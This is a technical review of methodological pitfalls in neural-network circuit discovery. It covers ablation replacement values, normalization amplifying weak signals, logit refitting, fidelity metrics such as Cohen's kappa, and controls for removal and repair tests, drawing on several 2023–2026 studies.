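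The replacement value can change which connections belong in a circuit, and a tiny transformer with a known mechanism shows that this is more than measurement error. A compiler generated the transformer's weights from a short program that reports, at each position, what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection, from the input to an attention head, matters only because it carries token positions. Positions are the same on every input, so resampling preserves them and the connection can be left out of the circuit, whereas zero ablation erases them and the connection has to stay.

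Conmy and colleagues (2023) treated the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer for this model, but they tested search methods that used resampling or an approximation to it, and these failed to recover the whole circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the three methods to ablate edges, as the third already did, and compared the results with the circuit required under resampling. All three methods then recovered that circuit perfectly. Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". For the name-choosing circuit, zero ablation is suitable if the explanation should include how the model decides that a name comes next. Using a mean over similar prompts instead leaves that decision out and isolates the choice between names.

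Li and Janson found similarly large effects on the same task in GPT-2 small. For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. The best 1,000-edge circuit they found under optimal ablation differed from the model 62% less than the best one found under mean ablation, and 88% less than the best one found under resampling.

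They take this as evidence that other methods underrate small circuits. That conclusion is fair if the question is how well the model could do without the deleted parts. But the result is weaker evidence that the circuit is the model's own mechanism, because the search now trains a replacement for every deleted component along with the mask. As one safeguard, Li and Janson compare the result with the intact model's predictions rather than the right answers. In the blocked pathway, if we chose $x$ to minimize task loss, we might well pick zero and open the pathway, whereas any value of 4 or more is ideal for matching the intact model and keeps the pathway shut. Gao and colleagues' circuit pruning minimizes task loss, so adding optimal constants without also changing the objective would probably make invented circuits more common.

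Li and Subramani (2026) found much less sensitivity to the replacement value in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They extracted circuits for six tasks from five dense language models and measured how much accuracy fell when they set a circuit's nodes to zero. They repeated the main experiments with mean ablation, replacing each node's value with its mean at that token position over altered versions of the task's prompts. Their conclusions about how task-specific the circuits are stayed the same. The accuracy drops under the two kinds of ablation correlated at 0.97 for circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.86 or 0.80 for circuits of single neurons, depending on how they selected the neurons.

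Switching to mean ablation did change some results. Li and Subramani measure necessity as how much more accuracy the model loses when the circuit is removed than when a random set of the same size is removed, divided by the intact model's accuracy. Averaged over all models, this measure changed by at most 0.05. But for one way of selecting neurons, it fell from 0.48 to 0.39 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.49 to 0.36 in its instruction-tuned version. Neuron circuits also looked more specific to their tasks with mean ablation. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 36 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, up from 29, and the gap for the other selection method rose from 27 to 31.

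This doesn't contradict Drori or Miller and colleagues. Li and Subramani removed circuits from otherwise intact models, so nearly all the nodes kept their normal values. A sufficiency test replaces almost everything, which gives the replacements far more influence. Li and Subramani also kept each circuit fixed while changing the ablation, whereas Drori repeated the search for each method, so the search could exploit whatever that method allowed. The choice of replacement probably matters less for testing a fixed circuit by removal than for finding a circuit.

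### Comparing circuit sizes

A statement such as "this task needs 12 nodes" is therefore incomplete. To compare it with another circuit, a reader needs to know the replacement value and, if it is an average or a resampled value, which data it came from and whether it varies by token position. The reader also needs to know any constants or output scales fitted after pruning, the target loss, and how the researcher calculated that loss. Drori, for example, scored the pronoun task over the whole vocabulary but the two-name task only on "him" versus "her", which is easier to satisfy because the circuit doesn't have to rule out other words.

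Gao and colleagues delete nodes because this is computationally simpler, but they report circuit size in edges. They count every edge between two surviving nodes, even if it does nothing for the task. They would prefer to prune edges directly, which could lower their counts without changing the model.

No single replacement suits every question:

| Question | Suitable replacement |
|---|---|
| What does the model need for the task, including constants? | Zero |
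| What does it need beyond its average state on ordinary text? | Mean over pretraining data |
| What decides between the answers, given this kind of prompt? | Mean over task prompts at each position, or a paired prompt |
| How well could the model do without this node's information? | Optimal constant |
| Does the circuit still work when the other nodes vary normally? | Resampled values |

Claims about weight-sparse circuits usually concern how a model handles a task in ordinary code, so the pretraining mean is a sensible replacement to use during the search. It supplies typical constants but not the details of the task. Because the search optimizes the mask for that replacement, a low loss under the same replacement is weak evidence for the circuit. A better test keeps the finished mask and changes only the replacement. If the circuit fails under zero ablation, it may just need some constants,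 which the researcher can identify and add to the explanation. Failure under resampling is more worrying if noise alone can't account for it, because the circuit then depends on other nodes staying constant, which never happens in the intact model.

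## Whether the rest of the model helps the circuit pass

A circuit receives more from outside than replacement values. Its activations also pass through the model's normalization layers, which the mask can't switch off and which don't count toward the circuit's size. During the search, researchers usually train the mask on the correct answers, even where the intact model would answer wrongly, and afterward they may adjust the circuit's outputs. All of this can help a circuit reach the target loss without working the way the model does.

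### How normalization amplifies a weak signal

Blocks keep adding to the residual stream, so a transformer rescales the stream before each block reads it and once more before computing the output. Gao and colleagues use RMSNorm, which divides every channel by the root mean square of all $d$ channels at that token:

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}.$$

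LayerNorm, a common alternative, first subtracts the average over the channels. In both cases the scale $s$ depends on every node that writes to the stream, so deleting some nodes rescales the contributions of the others.

In an example stream with four channels, ten nodes each write $0.4t$ to the first channel, where $t$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the right answer, so the first channel holds $\pm 4$. The other three channels also hold $\pm 4$, but for reasons unrelated to the task. The output stage multiplies the normalized first channel by 3 to get the log-odds.

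Now keep one of the ten nodes and delete everything else that writes to the stream. If the deleted nodes average zero, the first channel holds $\pm 0.4$, the others hold 0, and the scale drops from 4 to 0.2:

| | First channel | Scale | After normalization | Log-odds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | ±4 | 4 | ±1 | ±3 | 0.05 |
| One node, scale recomputed | ±0.4 | 0.2 | ±2 | ±6 | 0.002 |
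| One node, scale kept at 4 | ±0.4 | 4 | ±0.1 | ±0.3 | 0.55 |

A single node now performs better than all ten together. If we keep the scale at 4, the circuit needs seven of the ten nodes to reach the usual target loss of 0.15.

The strength of the node's signal hardly matters here. If only one of the $d$ channels is nonzero, normalization scales it to a magnitude of $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 45 for the 2,048 channels in most of the OpenAI models. Real circuits leave more channels nonzero because they keep nodes that write to them. Mean ablation also replaces the deleted nodes' activations with their means, so it should shrink the stream less than zero ablation does.

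### Freezing the scales

In an appendix to *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori checked whether normalization was helping his pruned circuits. The residual stream entering the final normalization was smaller in the pruned model than in the intact one. For each batch of prompts, he then ran the intact model, saved all its normalization scales, and made the circuit divide by those instead of its own. With the scales frozen this way, it took much larger circuits to reach a given loss. This fits his explanation that many nodes in the intact model each push slightly toward the right answer, and that a circuit with only a few of them relies on normalization to make up for the missing ones.

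Freezing the scales might also make the circuits more faithful, but the evidence is mixed. In the two-name task, the pronoun should match the first name, but many of Drori's circuits instead chose the opposite of the second name's gender. If that rule depends on an influence that is weak in the intact model, freezing the scales should make it harder to use. Circuits pruned with frozen scales generalized better to prompts with two names of the same gender in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one.

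This surprised Drori. It could be that the pruning settings happened to suit one model and not the other. Freezing was also never guaranteed to help, because both rules give the right answer on every pruning prompt. Freezing makes weak signals harder to use, but the second name's signal may not be weak in the smaller model. Drori still calls freezing "morally correct", though he says it doesn't fully fix the problem.

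The commenter who proposed adversarial pruning thinks it makes freezing scales at their intact-model values unnecessary. In the four-channel example, an adversary could restore the nodes that write to the three irrelevant channels. This would return the scale to about 3.5 and raise the one-node circuit's loss from 0.002 to 0.54, so a circuit that depends on a shrunken stream would fail the test. Another commenter wondered what would happen in models trained without normalization, which would have no scales to freeze.

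### Refitting the outputs

Gao and colleagues found that their circuits were often poorly calibrated once pruning ended, so they fitted a scale and shift to the final logits, using 16 steps of a standard optimizer. For a choice between two answers, we can write the effect on the log-odds $z$ as

$$z \;\to\; az + b.$$

Suppose a string-closing circuit gives log-odds of 5 for a double quotation mark when the string opened with a double mark, and 4 when it opened with a single mark. It predicts a double mark every time, so it is right half the time and has a loss of 2.01. Multiplying the log-odds by $a=4$ and adding $b=-18$ changes them to $+2$ and $-2$. The circuit is now always right, and its loss of 0.13 is low enough to pass.

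The refit didn't add any information about the quotation mark, since the circuit's outputs already differed between the two cases. But it supplied the threshold and some of the strength, which an intact model has to get from its own nodes. The bracket-counting circuit shows that such a refit can replace a fair amount of computation. Removing the circuit's last MLP block raises its loss, but Gao and colleagues found that they could remove the block if they rescaled channel 1079, which carries the signal for `]]`. They describe this rescaling as equivalent to the scale and shift that pruning fits to the logits. They also warn that rescaling nodes is a powerful intervention that can hide superposition if used freely.

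Refitting can also undo part of the effect of freezing. With the scale frozen at 4, the one-node circuit in the four-channel example has log-odds of only $\pm 0.3$, but setting $a=10$ brings them back to $\pm 3$. A researcher who freezes the final scale should therefore skip the refit or report the loss both with and without it. Frozen scales in earlier layers still constrain the circuit, because a weak signal there may fail to activate later nodes, and rescaling the logits can't fix that.

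### Correct answers or the model's own decisions

Like most circuit searches, the one by Gao and colleagues minimizes the loss against the correct answers. A circuit therefore scores better if it gives the correct answer where the full model is wrong.

Zhang measured this in weight-pruned vision transformers whose task was to tell one class of images from all others. With 90% of its weights removed, the model was 82.6% accurate, while circuits trained on the correct labels were 90.4% accurate. The circuits must therefore have disagreed with the model on at least 7.8% of the images.

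In a *swap control*, Zhang trained circuits to assign images of an unrelated class to the target class, which the model doesn't do. The circuits used 19.0% of the dense model's nodes and reached 92.9% accuracy on images held out from the search. When Zhang relabeled images at random, which left no rule to find, accuracy was 52.5%, close to chance. The search had therefore found a general rule and not just memorized the images.

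This is much like Drori's nonsense task, but Drori used zero ablation, while Zhang replaced deleted nodes with their averages. Mean ablation therefore doesn't prevent invented rules. The comparison is loose because 19.0% of Zhang's network is about 14,000 nodes, which give a search far more freedom than Drori's 30.

Zhang's remedy is to train the mask on the model's own decisions. If $\hat{y}(x)$ is the intact model's answer on input $x$, and $p_C$ is the probability that the circuit assigns to an answer, the loss becomes

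$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \ln p_C\big(\hat{y}(x)\,\big|\,x\big).$$

A circuit that corrects the model now has a higher loss than one that repeats its mistakes, so learning the swap no longer lowers the loss. But matching the model's decisions can't distinguish two rules that agree on all the pruning prompts, like those in Drori's two-name task. The decisions also don't show how confident the model was, so a circuit can match all of them while being much more confident than the model.

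If a model almost always answers correctly, it matters little whether the target is the model's decisions or the correct answers. Drori partly arranged this for his question task by keeping only sentences for which his dense model gave the right punctuation mark a probability above 0.8, counting only the period and the question mark. But he used the same sentences for the sparse models, which may have made mistakes on some of them.

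### Comparing circuits at equal fidelity

Circuit sizes are comparable only if the circuits do equally well. Gao and colleagues compare circuits at equal task loss, but circuits with the same loss may not be equally faithful to their models. Suppose one intact model has a task loss of 0.02 and another has 0.20. If the target loss is 0.15, the first model's circuit can do worse than the intact model, while the second model's circuit must do better than the intact model.

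Zhang instead compares circuits by how well their decisions agree with those of their own model. Raw agreement can mislead, because a model that rarely answers "yes" is easy to agree with. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the circuit and the model each answer "yes". Suppose two circuits each agree with their models on 85% of images. If the first circuit and its model both answer "yes" half the time, chance agreement is 50% and $\kappa$ is 0.70. If the second pair both answer "yes" 20% of the time, chance agreement is 68% and $\kappa$ is only 0.53.

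This matters for heavily pruned models, which recognize the target class less often. Circuits from a 90% sparse model had 14.2% of the nodes when Zhang matched circuits on raw agreement, and 15.9% when matched on $\kappa$.

The current version of *Sparse but Not Simpler* compares a dense model with four weight-pruned ones, which have 70% or 90% of their weights removed. After weight pruning, Zhang retrained each model briefly, either on the correct labels or to imitate the dense model's predictions (*distillation*). The circuit search then works as follows:

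1. For each of 100 classes, the circuit has to decide whether an image belongs to that class. It answers "yes" if the class has the highest logit. The target is the intact model's own decision.
2. Deleted nodes take their average value at the same position in the image.
3. Every LayerNorm divides by whichever is larger, the circuit's own scale or the intact model's scale on the same image. Zhang calls this the *LayerNorm clamp*.
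4. The search makes 45 passes over the training images in one fixed, shuffled order, with the same penalty per node for every model.
5. Zhang ranks the nodes in each finished circuit by their learned mask values and tests 37 smaller versions. For each class, the target is the lowest $\kappa$ that any model's full circuit reaches. The smallest version that reaches this target gives the circuit's size.

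Zhang first tried to freeze the scales exactly, as Drori did, but training became unstable. The averages that replace deleted nodes can make the stream much larger than it is in the intact model, and dividing by the intact model's smaller scale then produces enormous values. Nine circuits collapsed to zero nodes. The clamp avoids this by using the circuit's own scale whenever the stream has grown. When the stream has shrunk, it uses the intact model's scale, so normalization can't amplify a weak signal.

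### What the clamp changes

Zhang also ran the finished circuits without the clamp:

| | Dense model | 90% sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| $\kappa$ with the clamp | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| $\kappa$ without the clamp | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Nodes at equal $\kappa$, with the clamp | 15.0% | 15.8% |

Without the clamp, the dense model's circuits lose much more fidelity than the sparse model's, so they need more nodes to match them. This makes the sparse circuits look smaller by comparison than they do under the full protocol. On 20 classes, the distilled models' circuits were 0.77 percentage points larger than the dense model's at 70% sparsity and 0.29 points larger at 90% with the clamp, but 0.18 and 2.32 points smaller without it. Neither reduction was statistically distinguishable from zero, so the reversal in size is only suggestive, though the loss of fidelity is clear.

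The test also ran circuits under conditions the search had not prepared them for. Zhang also did the opposite test, taking circuits trained with free rescaling and the correct labels and holding the scales at the intact model's values. Accuracy fell by 22.6 points in the dense model, 19.2 at 70% sparsity and 11.3 at 90%. The dense model's circuits again lost the most accuracy, but this result has the opposite implication for size. If dense circuits gain the most from free rescaling during the search, then allowing it makes dense circuits in particular look too small. Whether free rescaling favors sparse or dense models therefore seems to depend on whether the search used it.

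The clamp also helps the circuit somewhat. The intact model's scale comes from running the whole network on the same image, so it could carry information about that image into the circuit. Zhang acknowledges that clamped circuits are not standalone networks. The help is probably small, since each normalization layer receives only one number per token, but averaging the scale over many images would remove this help.

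### How firm the size results are

Under the full protocol, the weight-pruned models' circuits were larger than the dense model's by less than one percentage point, or about 600 nodes at 90% sparsity. Zhang also retrained a second dense model, without pruning it, in the same way as the 70% sparse model that was retrained on labels. The sparse model's circuits were 0.58 points larger than the retrained dense model's, so retraining doesn't explain the whole increase.

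Other choices in the search change circuit size by much more than this. When the penalty per node rose fourfold, the dense model's circuits shrank from 20.6% of the nodes to 7.5%. Doubling the main penalty gave dense circuits 7.3 points smaller than trimmed ones with the same $\kappa$. The 15% figure is therefore not a good estimate of how many nodes the task needs. The comparison between models is more robust, because the weight-pruned models' circuits were larger at all three penalties.

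The difference in circuit size also depended on the order of the training images. Showing all images of the target class before the others made the distilled 90% sparse model's circuits 6.1 points larger than the dense model's. With the images shuffled, the difference on the same 20 classes was 1.46 points.

Some of the remaining difference may reflect fragility. Weight-pruned models lose more accuracy than dense ones when researchers ablate random nodes, so their circuits may need extra nodes to tolerate the ablation. Zhang tested this by giving deleted nodes their values on images of another class instead of their average values. The difference at 90% sparsity fell from 1.46 points to 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero, but at 70% it rose from 0.70 to 1.09. Fragility under mean ablation could account for most of the difference at 90%, but not at 70%. These results give no sign that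 weight pruning reduces the number of nodes in a circuit.

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported a much larger increase. Its circuits used 29.0% of the nodes in the dense model and 41.6% in the 70% sparse one. Zhang called this "representation spreading" and suggested that weight pruning distributes a computation over more nodes. That version had no clamp, and it compared circuits at whatever accuracy the search reached. Under the current protocol, the 12.6-point gap shrinks to less than one point.

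A separate test in the current version also counts against spreading. Zhang trained simple classifiers to recognize a class from a few MLP neurons. Classifiers using eight neurons from the early blocks did about as well in a 70% sparse model (0.880) as in the retrained dense one (0.884), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The March version also reported that the 70% sparse model's circuits had 2.5 times fewer edges than the dense model's circuits (12.9% of the dense model's total, compared with 32.4%). But only 30% of the weights survived pruning, so the sparse circuits used about 43% of the edges available to them, a larger share than the dense circuits used. The March version attributed part of the reduction to the network's sparsity. The current version finds a smaller difference in the same direction. The share of surviving weights used by circuits in weight-pruned models is 0.9 to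 2.0 percentage points higher than the share of weights used by the dense model's circuits. In both versions, weight pruning leaves circuits with fewer edges but not fewer nodes.

### Networks trained sparse from the start

Zhang didn't test networks that were sparse during training and says that they may behave differently. There is good reason to expect this, because a weight-pruned network starts with the organization it learned when it had many more connections, and two passes over the training data may not be enough to change it. Gao and colleagues remove connections during training, so their networks have much longer to form compact circuits.

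The size results are therefore little evidence for or against the 16-fold advantage that Gao and colleagues report for sparse models over dense ones. The measurement problems apply more directly to their work. They use models with normalization, train masks on the correct answers, and refit the logits afterwards. They don't mention freezing scales or using a clamp. Any of these choices could change the circuits' sizes, and the effect on the ratio depends on whether dense or sparse circuits benefit more.

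Free rescaling probably doesn't explain most of a 16-fold difference. In Zhang's experiments, the clamp shifted the comparison by at most a few percentage points of nodes, and judging by the circuits trained with free rescaling, dense models seem to benefit more from it. If that holds for language models, fixing the scales would increase the sparse models' advantage. But Zhang's networks were far less sparse than OpenAI's, so the pattern could differ.

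A direct test would prune a sparse and a dense language model with clamped scales, use each model's own decisions as the target, skip the refit, and compare circuits at equal $\kappa$. It would need prompts on which the models sometimes make mistakes, since otherwise their decisions would match the correct answers.

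## What removing a circuit shows about necessity

A removal test ablates only the circuit, so normalization and replacement values matter less than in a sufficiency test. Gao and colleagues found that their models do badly on a task once its circuit is removed, and they take this as evidence that the circuit is necessary. But a model can fail because it lost nodes that aren't specific to the task, and it can keep working after losing nodes that normally carry out the task.

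### Why a model fails or survives

Suppose a model can no longer close strings after we remove 12 nodes. Those nodes may have been closing the strings, or they may have supplied something every task needs, such as the identity of the current token or a constant that keeps later units above their thresholds. In the second case, the model would also have lost most of its other abilities.

Nodes with constant activations are mainly a problem for zero ablation, since mean ablation preserves their values. Neither method helps with nodes that vary with the input and serve many tasks.

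The result is just as ambiguous if the model can still do the task without the circuit. The circuit may be irrelevant, or it may have a duplicate that was already running, as with nodes A and B in the toy network for closing strings. Other nodes may also change what they do once the circuit is gone, which is called *self-repair*. When Wang and colleagues (2022) removed the attention heads that copy the right name to the output in GPT-2 small, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%. Heads that normally contribute little to the answer had started copying the name, and the researchers added these backups to their circuit.

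We can tell a backup from a duplicate by removing the circuit while freezing the remaining nodes at their values in the intact model. Suppose node A writes $3t$, where $t$ is $\pm 1$ depending on the right answer, and node B writes $3t$ only when A writes nothing. If we remove A, B writes $3t$ instead and the loss stays at 0.05. If we also freeze B at its usual value of zero, neither node writes the answer and the loss rises to 0.69. A duplicate would already write $3t$ in the intact model, so freezing it would change nothing.

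### Two controls for a removal test

Let $D_A(S)$ be the damage to task A from removing a set of nodes $S$, and let $C_A$ be the circuit for that task. One control is to remove random sets $R$ and calculate

$$D_A(C_A) - \mathbb{E}_R\left[D_A(R)\right].$$

Comparing the circuit's removal with the removal of random sets of nodes accounts for the damage that comes from losing that many nodes of any kind. The random sets should match the circuit in size, node type and layer, since removing a node in an early layer can disturb everything after it. In a weight-sparse network it would make sense to match the number of connections too, because removing a node with very few connections does little damage.

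A harder control is to remove the circuits $C_B$ for the other $n-1$ tasks:

$$D_A(C_A) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \ne A} D_A(C_B).$$

Most randomly chosen nodes have little effect, but a search selected the nodes in the bracket-counting circuit $C_B$ because they matter for something. If removing $C_B$ hurts string closing as much as removing the string circuit does, the two circuits probably share general-purpose nodes. We can also measure how removing the string circuit affects the other tasks.

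Running this test on OpenAI's 20 circuits would mean removing each one and scoring the model on all 20 tasks, which takes only 400 measurements and no new pruning. Circuits for related tasks should overlap somewhat, so the informative comparisons are between tasks that have little in common.

### What the controls found in dense models

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, first published in May 2026, Li and Subramani applied both controls to five dense models: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating expressions like "true and (false or true)", choosing the right name as in Wang and colleagues' study, answering multiple-choice questions about an object's color, and answering two sets of science exam questions, one easy and one hard.

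For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every node and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the nodes kept on at least half of the prompts. They used two scoring methods, *integrated gradients* and *relevance patching*. Both measure how much a node's activation changes between a prompt and an altered version of it, then multiply that change by an estimate of how strongly it affects the answer. The methods differ in how they make that estimate. The nodes were whole attention heads and MLP blocks in one set of experiments and single MLP neurons in another.

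They then measured accuracy on 200 new prompts with each circuit set to zero. Their necessity score uses the random control:

$$\frac{\text{acc}(M \setminus R) - \text{acc}(M \setminus C)}{\text{acc}(M)},$$

where $R$ is a random set of the same size as the circuit.

Results from a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, show why the subtraction matters. Late in training, removing a large circuit for the color task lowered accuracy from 93–98% to 28–30%. That drop alone would overstate the circuit's necessity, because removing random sets of the same size lowered accuracy to 38–63%. The necessity score is only about 0.1 to 0.4. For a smaller circuit on the same task, removing random sets lowered accuracy as much as removing the circuit.

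Their *specificity gap* is the harder control, with damage measured as lost accuracy. These are the averages over models and tasks:

| Nodes | Scoring method | Necessity | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 0.50 | 26.8 |

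The circuits in the top row have the highest necessity, but removing another task's circuit hurts performance almost exactly as much. A researcher who used only random sets as a control would have concluded that these circuits were specific to their tasks.

This is partly because the circuits share most of their nodes. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 heads and blocks appeared in all six circuits, and 14 were MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads mostly attends to the start of the text, whatever the task. The gaps for heads and blocks stayed small (1.6 and 6.9 points) when Li and Subramani used mean ablation, so constants don't seem to be the main problem.

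The random control is also weaker than it looks for these circuits. Li and Subramani drew the random sets from outside the circuit and matched them to it in size and in the mix of heads and blocks, though not in layer. But the addition circuit in Llama 3.2 3B includes all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, so none are left for a matching random set. Deleting every MLP block would presumably ruin performance on almost any task. The necessity of 0.56 may therefore reflect the importance of MLP blocks in general more than the importance of these circuits.

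Neuron circuits do much better on specificity, which is encouraging for weight-sparse models because their circuits are also made of fine-grained nodes. But the neurons in a task's circuit typically made up only about 4% of the nodes that mattered on any one prompt, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and blocks. A circuit can evidently be necessary and specific while leaving out most of the nodes that score as important for a given answer.

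A low specificity gap doesn't prove that a circuit is wrong. Li and Subramani point out that a model may reuse one operation, such as looking something up earlier in the text, for many tasks. The circuit would then be a real part of how the model does each task, but the researcher couldn't claim that it explains one task in particular, or that editing it would leave the other tasks unaffected.

### Survival without a backup

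In the same study, removing the neuron circuit for choosing names left accuracy on that task unchanged. A follow-up experiment in Gemma 2 2B suggests that the reason is something other than self-repair, which Wang and colleagues' findings on backup heads had made plausible.

Li and Subramani repeated their tests there with features in place of neurons. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to describe the model's activations as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing the 256 features that the name prompts had in common left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top-scoring features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template and that the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt, so the circuit missed the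 mechanism by keeping only what the prompts shared.

Logical expressions also had low necessity, but for a different reason. Gemma 2 2B got only 51% of the held-out expressions right, and guessing gives 50%, so it had almost no accuracy above chance to lose. The same problem can arise with any model that performs near chance before the removal.

Removing a circuit can also do damage that shows up in the loss but not in accuracy. If the removal cuts the right name's lead from 5 nats to 1, the model still gives the right answer every time. Removal tests on weight-sparse circuits use task loss, which rises when the lead shrinks.

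### When important nodes are missing from the circuit

We can also remove nodes from the model one at a time and check whether the circuit includes the ones whose removal does the most damage. Drori's circuits did badly on this test in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, but he suspects that many of the nodes they missed only keep activations in their normal range.

He could check this suspicion by removing the nodes that the circuit leaves out and measuring how much worse the network does on his other two tasks and on ordinary text. If those nodes only keep the network stable, removing them should hurt performance on all of these. If removing them mostly hurts the task the circuit is supposed to explain, the circuit is probably missing part of the mechanism.

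There is a further reason to be careful with single-node importance. Suppose three nodes write $3t$, $5s$ and $-5s$ to the output, where $t$ gives the right answer and $s$ is an unrelated fact, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. The last two cancel, so the model outputs $3t$:

| Nodes removed | Output | Task loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3t$ | 0.05 |
| The node that writes $3t$ | 0 | 0.69 |
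| The node that writes $5s$ | $3t - 5s$ | 1.06 |
| Both $s$ nodes | $3t$ | 0.05 |

Each of the two $s$ nodes looks more important than the $3t$ node, which is the only source of the right answer. A circuit containing just the $3t$ node would include only one of the three nodes that look most important. Duplicates cause the opposite error, because neither member of a pair looks important by itself. Drori's check is therefore best treated as a list of nodes to investigate. A low score can mean that the circuit is wrong or that the rest of the network needs balancing.

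### Repairing a damaged model

Far more changes can break a network than repair it, so Zhang ran an experiment that starts from a damaged model and restores part of it. *Sparse but Not Simpler* is mostly about circuit size, and it found that weight pruning did not reduce the number of nodes. This experiment instead tests whether the circuits contain what the model relies on.

Zhang started from the dense model's circuits for 100 image classes, then pruned 70% of the model's weights in a single round. The model was not retrained, so all the damage came from the missing weights. For each class separately, Zhang restored some of the pruned weights to their original values and left the others pruned. A weight counts as inside a circuit if it connects two of the circuit's nodes.

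If $\ell_c$ is the average log-probability of the right answer on images of class $c$, the share of the damage undone is

$$\frac{\sum_c \left(\ell_c^{\text{restored}} - \ell_c^{\text{pruned}}\right)}{\sum_c \left(\ell_c^{\text{dense}} - \ell_c^{\text{pruned}}\right)}.$$

Restoring pruned weights inside a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage from a method that deletes weights based on their size and the activity of their inputs, and 81% of the damage from a method that uses size alone. The restored weights were only a few percent of the weights in the model's blocks.

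Zhang used three controls. The first returned an equal number of weights from the circuits of other classes, and the second did so from random sets with the same number of nodes at each location in the network. The third returned weights from outside the circuit that matched the restored ones in layer and in the score the pruning method uses to rank weights, though it sometimes had up to 9% fewer of them. None of the controls undid more than 42% of the damage, and the class's own circuit undid more damage than each control in at least 98 of the 100 classes. When Zhang matched the numbers exactly within every layer and range of scores, the circuit undid 94% of the damage and the control undid 8% for the first pruning method.

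Pruning hurt the American alligator class most, lowering accuracy on its images from 92% to 48%. Restoring the class's own circuit brought accuracy back to 92% and recovered 79% of the lost log-probability, compared with 28% when the restored weights came from other classes' circuits.

Zhang also tried choosing weights by their estimated importance for each class, using five different scores. The best score undid about 65% of the damage. Some choices of weights raised the probability of the class on its own images but also made the model predict that class for images of other things, so they didn't count as repairs. Zhang found that the circuits didn't have this side effect.

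This is stronger evidence than removal alone. Removing a set of nodes can damage a model because the nodes supply constants or general-purpose signals, but other classes' circuits should supply those too, and restoring those circuits helped much less. The experiment also doesn't replace any activations, so the result can't depend on a choice between zero and mean ablation. And Zhang didn't train the masks to repair a pruned model, so they weren't optimized for this test.

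The experiment was limited to circuits from dense models, which Zhang had damaged by pruning once to 70%. The circuits were also large, with roughly 15% of the network's nodes, so a successful repair doesn't show that every node in them matters. The same result for a 12-node circuit would be much more impressive. The experiment also might not expose a circuit with the wrong rule. If two rules agree on every test image, restoring the weights behind either one could bring back the right answers.

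The same experiment would have to change for models like OpenAI's, which were sparse during training and have no dense version to restore. A researcher could delete a random share of the nonzero weights, restore the deleted weights inside one task's circuit, and compare how much performance on that task recovers with the recovery from restoring other tasks' circuits. If a 12-node circuit is responsible for closing strings, restoring the few edges between its nodes should help far more than restoring equally many edges elsewhere. Recovery might be incomplete even for a correctly identified circuit, because the rest of the damaged network could interfere with it.

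### Scoring the same nodes on both tests

A circuit's size can depend on whether we require it to be sufficient or necessary. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, measured both for the same sets of units. They start from a dense model and approximate a weight matrix $W$ by a product of two sparse matrices:

$$W \approx AB.$$

Each column of $A$, together with the matching row of $B$, forms a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. They rank the units by their estimated effect on a task and take the top $k$ as a circuit $S_k$. Let $Q$ be the average gap between the logits of right and wrong answers on new prompts. The two scores are

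$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{Q(\text{only } S_k \text{ kept})}{Q(\text{all units kept})}, \qquad \text{necessity drop} = Q(\text{all units kept}) - Q(S_k \text{ removed}).$$

Yan and colleagues set the units they leave out or remove to their average values. For each score, they report the smallest circuit that reaches a given target. They don't require one circuit to reach both targets, but because the sets are nested, such a circuit would have to be at least as large as the larger of the two. In the toy network with duplicates A and B, the top-ranked node alone is sufficient, but necessity requires both nodes. A large difference between the two sizes is therefore a sign of redundancy.

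They replaced one MLP matrix in layer 8 of GPT-2 small and tested four tasks, including choosing names and pronouns. Their circuits reached the same sufficiency and necessity targets with substantially fewer edges than circuits from a transcoder or a modified version of Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition. The advantage persisted with zero ablation. For example, to keep full performance on a task about choosing a larger number, a sparser version of their method needed 12,303 edges, while a transcoder needed 184,320.

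That comparison somewhat overstates their method's advantage, because the sparser version was a slightly worse copy of the original model. Edge counts also depend heavily on the type of unit. Each feature in this transcoder can connect to all 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs of the matrix, so 184,320 edges correspond to only 48 features. However, Yan and colleagues generally found an advantage when they counted units too. They saw similar reductions in edges on three tasks in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and in Qwen3.5-27B, again replacing one matrix in each.

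The sufficiency scores are weaker evidence here than they would be for a whole-model circuit, because when researchers replace a single matrix, the rest of the model keeps running and may be able to do the task without it. In one GPT-2 experiment, three units retained 96% of performance on a task about documenting Python functions. Those units may perform the matrix's role in the task, or the matrix may hardly matter for the task. The necessity drop helps distinguish these possibilities, since removing the units would barely reduce performance if the matrix hardly mattered. But the drop is calculated without subtracting the damage from removing random units or another task's circuit, so it can't show that the units are specific to the task.

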